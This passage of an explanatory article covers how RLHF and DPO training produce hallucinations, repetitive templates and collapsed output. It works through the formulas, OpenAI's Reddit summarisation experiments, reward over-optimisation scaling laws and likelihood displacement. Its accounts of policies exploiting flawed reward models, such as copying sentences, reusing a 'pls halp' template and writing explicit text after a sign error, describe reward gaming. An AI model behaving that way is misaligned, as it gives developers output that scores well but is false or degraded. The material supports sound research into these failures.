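# Hallucination and degenerate output in preference-optimised text generators

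## How preference optimisation works and what counts as a failure

Preference optimisation is a stage in the training of text generators. It takes a model that already writes fluently and trains it to favour the answers that people, or a stand-in for people, preferred when they compared several. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, a survey by Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), lists GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Llama among the models trained this way.

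Preference optimisation usually makes answers more useful, but it can also produce a model that confidently states invented facts, ignores the document it should summarise, repeats one phrase until it reaches its length limit, or uses the same few words in answer after answer. Developers can miss these failures because the metrics they watch during training may stay good while the text gets worse. The formula that the training maximises partly explains this, as a small example shows.

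### From example answers to a reward model

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer, given the prompt, is the product of the probabilities assigned to the answer's tokens.

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of example answers that people wrote or selected. But Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one. They add that imitation can be the wrong goal, since a model should be aware of a misconception that half the population holds but should not assert it in half of its answers.

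So the developers have the SFT model write two answers to each prompt and ask people which is better. To turn these choices into scores they commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

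Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. The reward model is a neural network, often a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding a hundred points to every answer to a prompt would not change the result. The scores summarise labellers' choices and do not separately measure truth. A labeller who cannot check a date may well choose a smoother answer that gets the date wrong.

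### The objective of RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the text generator under training goes by the name of the policy, written π. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, acts as an anchor. The objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

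The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. This is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The setting β determines how many points of reward are subtracted for each nat.

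Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. How well it does either job depends on β, as the solution of the problem makes plain. The policy that maximises the objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

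where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by the exponential of the reward divided by β, and rescales.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one true and one fluent but false, and the reference model gives each of them a probability of 50%. The reward model mistakenly scores the false answer one point higher. With β = 1, this error multiplies the false answer's odds by e, about 2.7, and raises its probability to 73%. With β = 0.1, the same error multiplies the odds by e^10, about 22,000, and raises the probability above 99.99%.

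The difference arises because β sets the penalty for each nat of divergence. Moving all the probability onto the false answer would raise the average reward by half a point and add about 0.69 nats of divergence. At β = 1 the penalty would be 0.69 points, which is more than the gain, so the optimum stops well short of that move. At β = 0.1 the penalty would be only 0.07 points, so the optimum puts almost all the probability on the false answer.

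Real prompts have an enormous number of possible answers, and an overrated one may be rare before optimisation. The table also includes a case where the reference model gives the false answer once in a thousand attempts and every other answer scores one point lower.

| β | Factor by which the odds grow | False answer, starting at 50% | False answer, starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.3% |
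| 0.5 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 99.3% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 96% |

The rare falsehood stays rare at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it makes up nearly all of the model's replies to that prompt.

The formula describes the end point of perfect optimisation, but a real run stops before reaching it, at a place that also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the same β in two papers may not anchor the policy equally strongly. The example also makes the optimistic assumption that the reward model's error stays fixed at one point. In practice, the error can grow as the policy moves away from the answers that labellers compared, and eventually a higher score no longer means better text. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

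### DPO, and a loss made of differences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model. They solved the formula above for the reward. Up to a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt, the reward equals β times the logarithm of the policy's probability over the reference model's. When they put this into the Bradley–Terry model the constant cancelled, and what remained was a loss that needs only pairs of answers, the preferred one y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻:

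$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y^+) - s(y^-)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Each training step in direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. "Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" reports that, in its experiments, a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

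The quantity in square brackets is the preference margin, which is how much more highly the policy scores the preferred answer than the rejected one. Held-out ranking accuracy is the share of unseen pairs with a positive margin. Developers watch both measures. Both are easy to compute because they need only the probabilities of existing answers, so developers don't have to generate or read any of the policy's own text.

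DPO drops the reward model, but the same arithmetic applies to the two answers. If 73 labellers in 100 pick the fluent falsehood, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 1/β. A policy that starts out equally likely to give either answer then again gives the falsehood 73% of the time at β = 1, and over 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1. If the dataset holds only one judgement per pair, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the margin grows.

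The loss also depends only on the difference between the two scores. Subtracting ten nats from both log-probabilities leaves the loss, the margin and the ranking accuracy unchanged, but makes the policy about 22,000 times less likely to write either answer. The lost probability has to go to other text, which the preference data may not cover at all. In practice the preferred answer's own probability often falls while its margin grows, an effect called likelihood displacement. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that rank well but write badly, treats moderate displacement as routine and not in itself a fault. *ECHO* also emphasises that shifting both scores equally has no effect on any ranking loss of this kind, including SimPO, a relative of DPO that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and has no reference model.

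### False statements and unsupported ones

"Hallucination" covers at least two faults, and they need different tests. A factual hallucination is a false statement about the world that the model presents as true. An unfaithful hallucination is a statement unsupported by the source the answer should follow, such as an article to summarise, a retrieved page or an image to describe. An answer can have either fault without the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that says Google was founded in 2001 and an answer that says 1998. The answer is correct but unfaithful to its source, whereas repeating the date in the prompt would have been faithful but false.

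Surveys from *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) make the same distinction between factuality and faithfulness. The older terms, intrinsic and extrinsic, are less safe to compare across papers. *OpenFActScore* (2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as information that is not in the prompt, which may still be true. The *HalluLens* benchmark (2025) defines it as content inconsistent with the model's training data.

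Bang and colleagues go further and argue that a factual error is not in itself a hallucination. Their example is a model whose training data end in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games have taken place. The answer is consistent with the training data, which are out of date. This distinction is useful for diagnosis, since newer data would correct that error but would not stop the model from inventing things. It matters less for judging the effect of preference optimisation, provided that the starting model is also tested. Both models share the same pre-training data and therefore much the same outdated information, so a rise in false statements after optimisation needs another explanation.

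Claim checking is the usual measure of factual hallucination. The checker, now often a language model, splits an answer into small claims and compares each with a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that the source supports. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes detectors that retrieve evidence from the web and from knowledge bases. A claim missing from the knowledge source may still be true, so the score's reliability depends on the quality of the source.

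Refusals should be counted separately because, as Bang and colleagues note, a model that declines more questions will make fewer false claims without knowing any more than before. They therefore ask two kinds of question. Some have answers in Wikipedia, so refusing to answer counts as a failure. Others are about things that do not exist, and the model should refuse them. In one example, a model is asked about Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop, and praises its collection of novels.

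To detect unfaithful hallucination, a checker compares the output only with the source. People can mark the unfaithful words by hand, as the annotators of the RAGTruth dataset did for answers based on retrieved documents, according to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). Automatic checkers often use natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) cites evidence that in well-resourced languages such checkers often do better than counts of shared words, especially when the output directly contradicts the source.

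### Text that has broken down

Degenerate output is text too broken as language to be judged true or false, such as loops, word salad and near-empty answers. When most of a model's sampled answers look like this, the model has reached generation collapse. In a milder form, each answer reads well on its own, but the same words or phrases appear in far too many of them. This repetition can be detected only by counting words and phrases across many answers.

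The standard measure of looping is n-gram repetition, where an n-gram is a run of n tokens. Papers apply different rules, so their looping rates are not comparable. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count an answer as looping if some run of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, look for a phrase of at least ten characters that occurs five or more times in a row and fills at least 5% of the output.

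Repetition counts miss text that breaks down without repeating itself exactly. In one model that Li and colleagues trained, the ordinary degeneration score was 0%, yet 11 of the 12 saved samples cycled through forms of the word "crash". They added a count of samples in which one word stem dominates. They also added the starting model's negative log-likelihood of the samples, which needs no list of symptoms. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives each token of the tuned model's text, averaged over all tokens. It rises sharply when the text is word salad. A value of 3 nats means that the starting model gave a typical token a probability of about 5%.

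The likelihood measure gives good scores to fluent false statements, and it scores a welcome change of style somewhat worse than the old style. It may also score loops well, because a model assigns higher probability to continuing a repetition the longer it lasts, as Pipis and colleagues observed in their traces. The measure should therefore be used with the repetition count, which finds loops more easily than other failures.

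Looping, however frequent, does not by itself prove that preference optimisation went wrong. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested three base models, with no instruction tuning, on LoopBench, their set of 700 tasks designed to provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The models looped on 16% to 22% of these tasks, but on only 0% to 3.3% of the questions in two ordinary sets of hard questions. One of those sets was a mathematics contest with thirty problems, where 3.3% is a single problem.

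Sampling settings also affect the rate of degenerate output. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. Pipis and colleagues found that a small reasoning model looped in 30% of its answers at temperature zero, and that higher temperatures removed most of the looping. Kwon and Zou prompted sixteen tuned models without the formatting that normally marks a message as part of a chat, and found degenerate text in 6.8% of the outputs. To attribute a loop to preference optimisation, an experimenter has to run the starting model on the same prompts with the same sampling settings.

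### Automatic metrics and their validity

People cannot read every answer from every version of a model, so developers also use three kinds of automatic metric. Word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE count the words and phrases that an output shares with a text written by a person. They take little compute and are easy to reproduce, but they barely penalise small errors that matter. For example, "Google was founded in 2001" shares four of its five words with "Google was founded in 1998". Learned metrics are neural networks that predict how people would rate an output, usually after training on past human ratings. A reward model is a learned metric that developers use as a training target. The third kind uses a general language model as a judge, which grades an answer or picks the better of two. The chat benchmarks AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which Winata and colleagues place in this category, work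 this way.

A metric is valid for a particular use if its scores track quality on the outputs that use produces, including those of a model optimised against the metric. Held-out ranking accuracy, for instance, may be a valid measure of whether a policy can order two given answers, but it is a poor guide to the quality of the policy's own writing. Li and colleagues found near-perfect ranking accuracy in a model that could do little except repeat itself. Bang and colleagues raise the general concern, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. They call for benchmarks broad enough to discourage narrow optimisation.

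The last column of the table shows how a careful check can still miss the problem. The starting model gives the overrated answer once in a thousand attempts. Someone who compares the reward model with human judgement on 500 of the starting model's answers has a 61% chance of not seeing the overrated answer at all, and a single disagreement in 500 would hardly lower the agreement rate. The reward model is accurate on those answers. After training at β = 0.1, the overrated answer makes up 96% of the output, and the reward model gives it the top score every time. Grading the result with the same reward model, or a closely related one, would confirm the mistake, a problem called metric interference. The check has to use answers from the tuned model and a grader that does not share the reward model's errors.

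## Reddit summaries and the over-optimised reward model

OpenAI researchers described the first well-documented failures of this kind in 2019 and 2020, while training language models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. People who write long Reddit posts often add a short summary marked TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), so the site has millions of posts with human-written summaries.

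### Summarisers that copied

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained one version of a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to summarise Reddit posts and another to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labellers at the contractor Scale AI saw four summaries at a time and picked the best, and the researchers collected up to 60,000 labels for each task. They kept collecting labels during training and retrained the reward model 19 times on the growing set.

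The trained models mostly copied from the source, reproducing whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, although they had no built-in copying mechanism. Labellers chose the models' summaries over the human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But they slightly preferred an even simpler summary, the first three sentences of the source, choosing it over the models' output in 55% of comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news.

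This happened partly because labellers had instructions to penalise inaccurate and redundant summaries but none about copying. Sentences copied from a post are almost always faithful to it, so labellers rewarded the starting model's summaries when it happened to copy. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some labellers took a shortcut, because finding a copied sentence in the source is much quicker than checking a paraphrase.

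The researchers did not catch this while it was happening. Labels went into the reward model as they arrived, so a careless labeller's choices could influence training before anyone noticed. In four-way choices, where guessing gives 25%, the researchers also agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, and with the hired labellers less than half the time.

To see how copying affected truthfulness, the researchers read 30 summaries from each model on each dataset and counted those that made only claims the source supported.

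| Training | Accurate Reddit summaries | Accurate news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| SFT | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| SFT, then RLHF | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| RLHF only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Preference optimisation greatly reduced unfaithful hallucination here, but in a way that defeats much of the purpose of a summary. The SFT models did paraphrase, but they often swapped names or merged parts of different sentences into a claim the source did not make. The models trained with SFT and then RLHF copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. They were hardly more accurate than SFT alone, and with 30 summaries per model, a difference of one or three summaries means little.

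The copying models scored lower than the SFT models on ROUGE, the word-overlap metric, on both datasets. The models trained with SFT and then RLHF scored highest, so a developer who relied on ROUGE would have kept a Reddit model that was accurate in 11 cases out of 30. If the developer had relied on the labellers' votes instead, they would have picked the copying model without learning why the labellers preferred it. Using the same group of labellers to train and evaluate a model is a form of metric interference, with the labellers' judgements as the metric. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous", since a good result shows only that the model fits those labellers' choices.

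### The run with the reversed sign

The same project also trained a model to continue passages of fiction in a positive and happy way. During one run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. The instructions had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so these now earned the highest reward. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

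The error that reversed the reward also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language instead of producing the gibberish that a reversed reward usually would. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggested that labellers should be able to halt a training run, as Toyota workers can stop an assembly line by pulling a cord.

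In another run, Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier of Amazon reviews as the reward and removed the penalty. Without it, the model continued a passage with a string of disconnected words that included "easily easily easily", and two separate attempts at the same passage were nearly identical. A repetition count would detect this output but not the explicit stories, which were fluent.

### Better labels, and a reward model pushed too far

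Many of the same researchers tried again with larger models and better labels in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They sent out comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking agreement. Labellers now agreed with the researchers in 77% of two-way comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

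The team used 123,169 Reddit posts whose own summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, so that length would have less influence on the ratings. The policies had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters and began as SFT models. The team then trained them on the RLHF objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.

Labellers preferred the smaller RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. They preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries about 65% of the time, even after a correction for their greater length lowered the figure by about five points. Labellers also rated accuracy on a seven-point scale, with a maximum of five for any summary that included something not in the post, and the RLHF models again did better than the SFT models. Copying does not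 explain the larger model's result, since its overlap with the post, measured in pairs of neighbouring words, was 46%, against 49% for the SFT model of the same size.

These labels also help to explain why labellers in 2019 preferred opening sentences to human-written summaries. The new labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human summary. The researchers examined 20 cases where the opening sentences won by a wide margin and mostly agreed with the labellers, because ten of the human summaries contained information missing from the article. On Reddit, however, the new labellers rated copied sentences poorly, whereas the 2019 labellers had preferred the first three sentences to the human summary 97% of the time. The earlier result therefore probably came partly from poor reference summaries in the news data and partly from labellers taking shortcuts on Reddit.

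Stiennon and colleagues then tested how far they could optimise against a reward model. They trained policies against an earlier, 1.3-billion-parameter version, using different values of β, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the ratings. With heavier optimisation, the ratings fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

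Modest reductions in β moved the policy much further from the SFT model. A policy trained against this reward model with β = 0.10 ended 3.8 nats from the SFT model, one with 0.07 ended 9.4 nats away, and one with 0.05 ended 19 nats away. The study's final policies, trained against later reward models, ended 18 and 14 nats away.

The published samples of over-optimised summaries come from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from the SFT model. For a summary of about 50 tokens, that averages 5 nats per token, so the policy made a typical token of its own text roughly 150 times as probable as the SFT model did.

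These summaries follow one template. Someone "stubbornly" puts something off or refuses to change, usually despite a reasonable offer of compromise. This is "negatively effecting" two areas of life, and the writer wants an awful policy changed, "pls halp". The same template and misspellings appear in summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a password left on a work computer and a roommate who secretly collects rent from a guest.

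Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries keep the rough gist of each post. But it seems unlikely that so many of the posters had offered a compromise, so the template probably introduced false claims as well as bad prose. Counting repetition within each summary would barely detect the problem, because most of the repetition is between summaries.

The reward models had appeared reliable on ordinary summaries. When the researchers reversed the roles of the people in a summary, the models scored the original higher at least 93% of the time. On news articles, the larger model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%).

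The reward models showed weaknesses on less ordinary summaries. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model scored the shorter version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it about three-quarters of the time. On summaries of posts from a forum where people recount embarrassing mistakes and do not ask for advice, the smaller model usually gave a higher score after the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end. Under enough optimisation, an error like that could well lead to summaries that all end with a request for advice.

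ROUGE was an even worse target than the reward model. The researchers compared targets by best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the one a metric scores highest is kept, with n up to 2,048. Human ratings peaked at a smaller n with ROUGE than with a reward model, and the peak was much lower. ROUGE was also a less reliable judge of the RLHF model's summaries. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the SFT models, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, between summaries from the RLHF model. Testing ROUGE only on SFT summaries would have missed this drop. The larger reward model still agreed with labellers on 62% of the RLHF comparisons.

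### A gold reward model in place of people

Human ratings cost too much for researchers to measure this rise and fall at hundreds of points. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs as better. The researchers trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. The prompts covered many kinds of instruction, not just summarising.

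They described the results with two curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold score, set to zero for the starting policy, follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The β in these curves is a fitted coefficient that measures how strongly the curve bends downwards, so a larger value means that over-optimisation sets in sooner. It is unrelated to the β that weights the KL penalty in RLHF, where a larger value holds the policy closer to its starting point. The values of α and β differ between the two curves.

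For best-of-n sampling, researchers can calculate the divergence directly as log n − (n − 1)/n. This example uses the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Number of samples n | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 148 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The score peaks at d = 2. By d = 3 it has fallen to the level reached with about six samples, and at d = 4 it is back to its value before optimisation. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

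Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n. With the same invented coefficients, its curve would peak at a d of about 20, or roughly 400 nats. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that, at equal average reward, labellers judged best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally good, although the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point.

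The two coefficients roughly correspond to two ways a proxy goes wrong. If its scores are the gold scores plus random noise, optimisation selects partly for the noise. When the noise varies as much as the gold score, only half of the proxy's apparent gain is real. This flattens the curve, but the gold score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. In the reinforcement-learning runs, larger proxies had a smaller fitted β, while α barely changed. A larger policy reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one.

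The KL penalty helped less than its usual justification suggests. In runs with different penalties, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at the same distance, widening the gap between apparent and real quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their other training settings.

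### The same hump without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can over-optimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) returned to the Reddit summaries and trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β each, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. The DPO loss keeps rewarding a larger preference margin, while IPO penalises margins above a fixed target and SLiC stops rewarding increases once the margin is large enough. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the human-written ones.

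For all three methods, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. The runs with a weak anchor to the reference model reached their best win rate after only 25% of the training data and then declined. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other two methods and showed little or none at the largest model size.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve more firmly than they support Gao and colleagues' exact formula.

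Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relation between held-out ranking accuracy and win rate, and training loss was no better a predictor. The probability of the preferred answers fell during training, as it often does under DPO. The summaries improved at first as it fell, then got worse. This rise and fall remained after a correction for length, so a preference for long summaries cannot fully explain it. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, but Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same pattern with human labellers, so GPT-4's own preferences are unlikely to have created it.

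### More data, fresh labels and several reward models

Recent work confirms the early part of the curve and adds the amount of preference data to it. Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons gave better gold scores, and that fewer than about 2,000 hardly helped at all, but they had no clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, the largest possible improvement in gold score grows roughly as

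$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It implies that developers gain little by letting K grow much beyond the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data would justify raising K by only about 2.3 nats. The formula describes a ceiling that levels off, so it does not predict how steeply quality falls when a run goes too far.

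Developers can also retrain the reward model on the policy's latest summaries. Stiennon and colleagues did this between batches. The training data for their final reward models included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries by policies optimised against the previous version. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Under these assumptions, splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds βd log k to the gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Retraining would reduce the errors that come from unfamiliar answers, but not the part of the loss that Gao and colleagues attribute to noise in the scores.

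New labels cost money, and retraining a large reward model at every step takes computing time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less demanding method called R2M. It feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and updates only a small part of that model after each training step. The paper reports a 6.3% gain in win rate on the Reddit summaries over the same reinforcement-learning method without R2M.

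The method needs no new human labels because it treats the answers with the highest and lowest current reward as the preferred and rejected ones. This is also its weakness, because if the reward model already gives its highest score to the "pls halp" template, the update will train it to score the template as the better answer.

Another approach is to train several reward models and lower the reward where they disagree or are uncertain. Aouad and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both cite 2023 work on such ensembles as a remedy for over-optimisation. An ensemble should help when the models make different mistakes on unfamiliar text. It can do little about a mistake they all share, and reward models trained on the same labels are likely to share some. If Ziegler and colleagues had trained ten reward models in 2019, all ten would probably have favoured copying.

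### Limits of the gold model

A gold reward model can't reveal that kind of error, because these experiments treat the gold score as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. A gold model trained on the 2019 labels, for example, would give high scores to copied sentences. Optimising against a proxy that matched it perfectly would produce a summariser that copies, and the gold score would keep rising with no sign of over-optimisation.

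The gold model may also resemble its proxies too closely. Gao and colleagues built both from the same family of networks, and they caution that correlated errors between reward models could make their results a poor guide to real training. If gold and proxy overrate the same bad answers, the measured gap is too small. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using different model families for the two, although the gold model's labels were still the proxies' only source of information about quality. They also tested noisy labels by having the gold model sometimes pick the lower-scoring answer at random. This doesn't test the effect of shortcuts that many labellers take, which, unlike random errors, don't average out as labels accumulate.

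A gold score also doesn't show what has gone wrong with the text. In the worked example, the score drops from 1.00 to 0.75 between d = 2 and d = 3, and the drop would be the same whether the policy had started to invent facts or to end every answer with a plea for help. Someone has to read the answers to find out which.

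## Models that rank answers well but repeat one word

In the Reddit experiments with DPO, held-out ranking accuracy had no visible relation to the quality of the summaries. The mismatch between ranking and writing was much larger in later experiments, where one model picked the best of four unseen answers 99.5% of the time but wrote almost nothing except the non-word "textt", over and over.

### A falling loss and a vanishing answer

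Suppose the possible replies to a prompt fall into three groups: the preferred answer, the rejected answer and all other replies. Training could change the probabilities of these groups in two ways.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Everything else | Margin | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Preferred answer rises | 0.545 | 0.055 | 0.40 | 2.30 | 0.585 |
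| Preferred answer falls | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 2.30 | 0.585 |

In the last row, the log-ratio to the starting model is ln(0.10/0.30) = −1.10 for the preferred answer and ln(0.01/0.30) = −3.40 for the rejected one. The margin between them is 2.30, so the loss is −log σ(0.1 × 2.30) = 0.585. The policy now ranks the pair correctly, but the preferred answer's probability has fallen by two thirds, and 89% of replies will be neither answer. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer had become more likely, as long as the margin was still 2.30.

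In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the preferred answer's probability during preference training. They call it benign when the lost probability goes to answers about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones.

### Preferring "No" and getting "Yes"

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on small models, large datasets or long answers. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt gave a statement and the model had to say whether it agreed. After a short round of SFT on the preferred token, they applied DPO. They repeated the experiment with ten different prompts.

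Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. This was harmless, because the probability moved to variants such as "yes". But training the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised the probability of "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" shifted probability towards "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

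The explanation lies in the model's last layer. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the final hidden state, and the output layer holds a vector of the same length for every token. A token's raw score, or logit, is the inner product of its vector with the hidden state. To first order, a DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

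In a simplified example, these vectors have one dimension, running from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. "No" minus "Never" is +0.5, so the step moves the hidden state towards agreement. The logit of "Never" changes by −0.75, that of "No" by −0.5 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" rises relative to both. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the same subtraction removes much of what two similar answers have in common.

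For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). If H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and rejected answers, then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. In every model they tested, a higher-scoring group produced a larger fall in the preferred answers' probability. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall.

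Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct solely to refuse unsafe requests. They had the model write two answers to each request and marked refusals as preferable. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. After training, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts and by a similar amount on unseen prompts.

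Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. Filtering stopped working once the researchers kept much more than 15% of the pairs, so it required discarding most of the dataset. They also acknowledge that DPO usually improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that setting.

### Squeezing probability into the likeliest answer

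Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, looked at what happens when training pushes down an answer that the model already considers unlikely. For a single token r, with p for the current probabilities and η for the step size, a step that lowers r's log-probability changes the logits z as follows:

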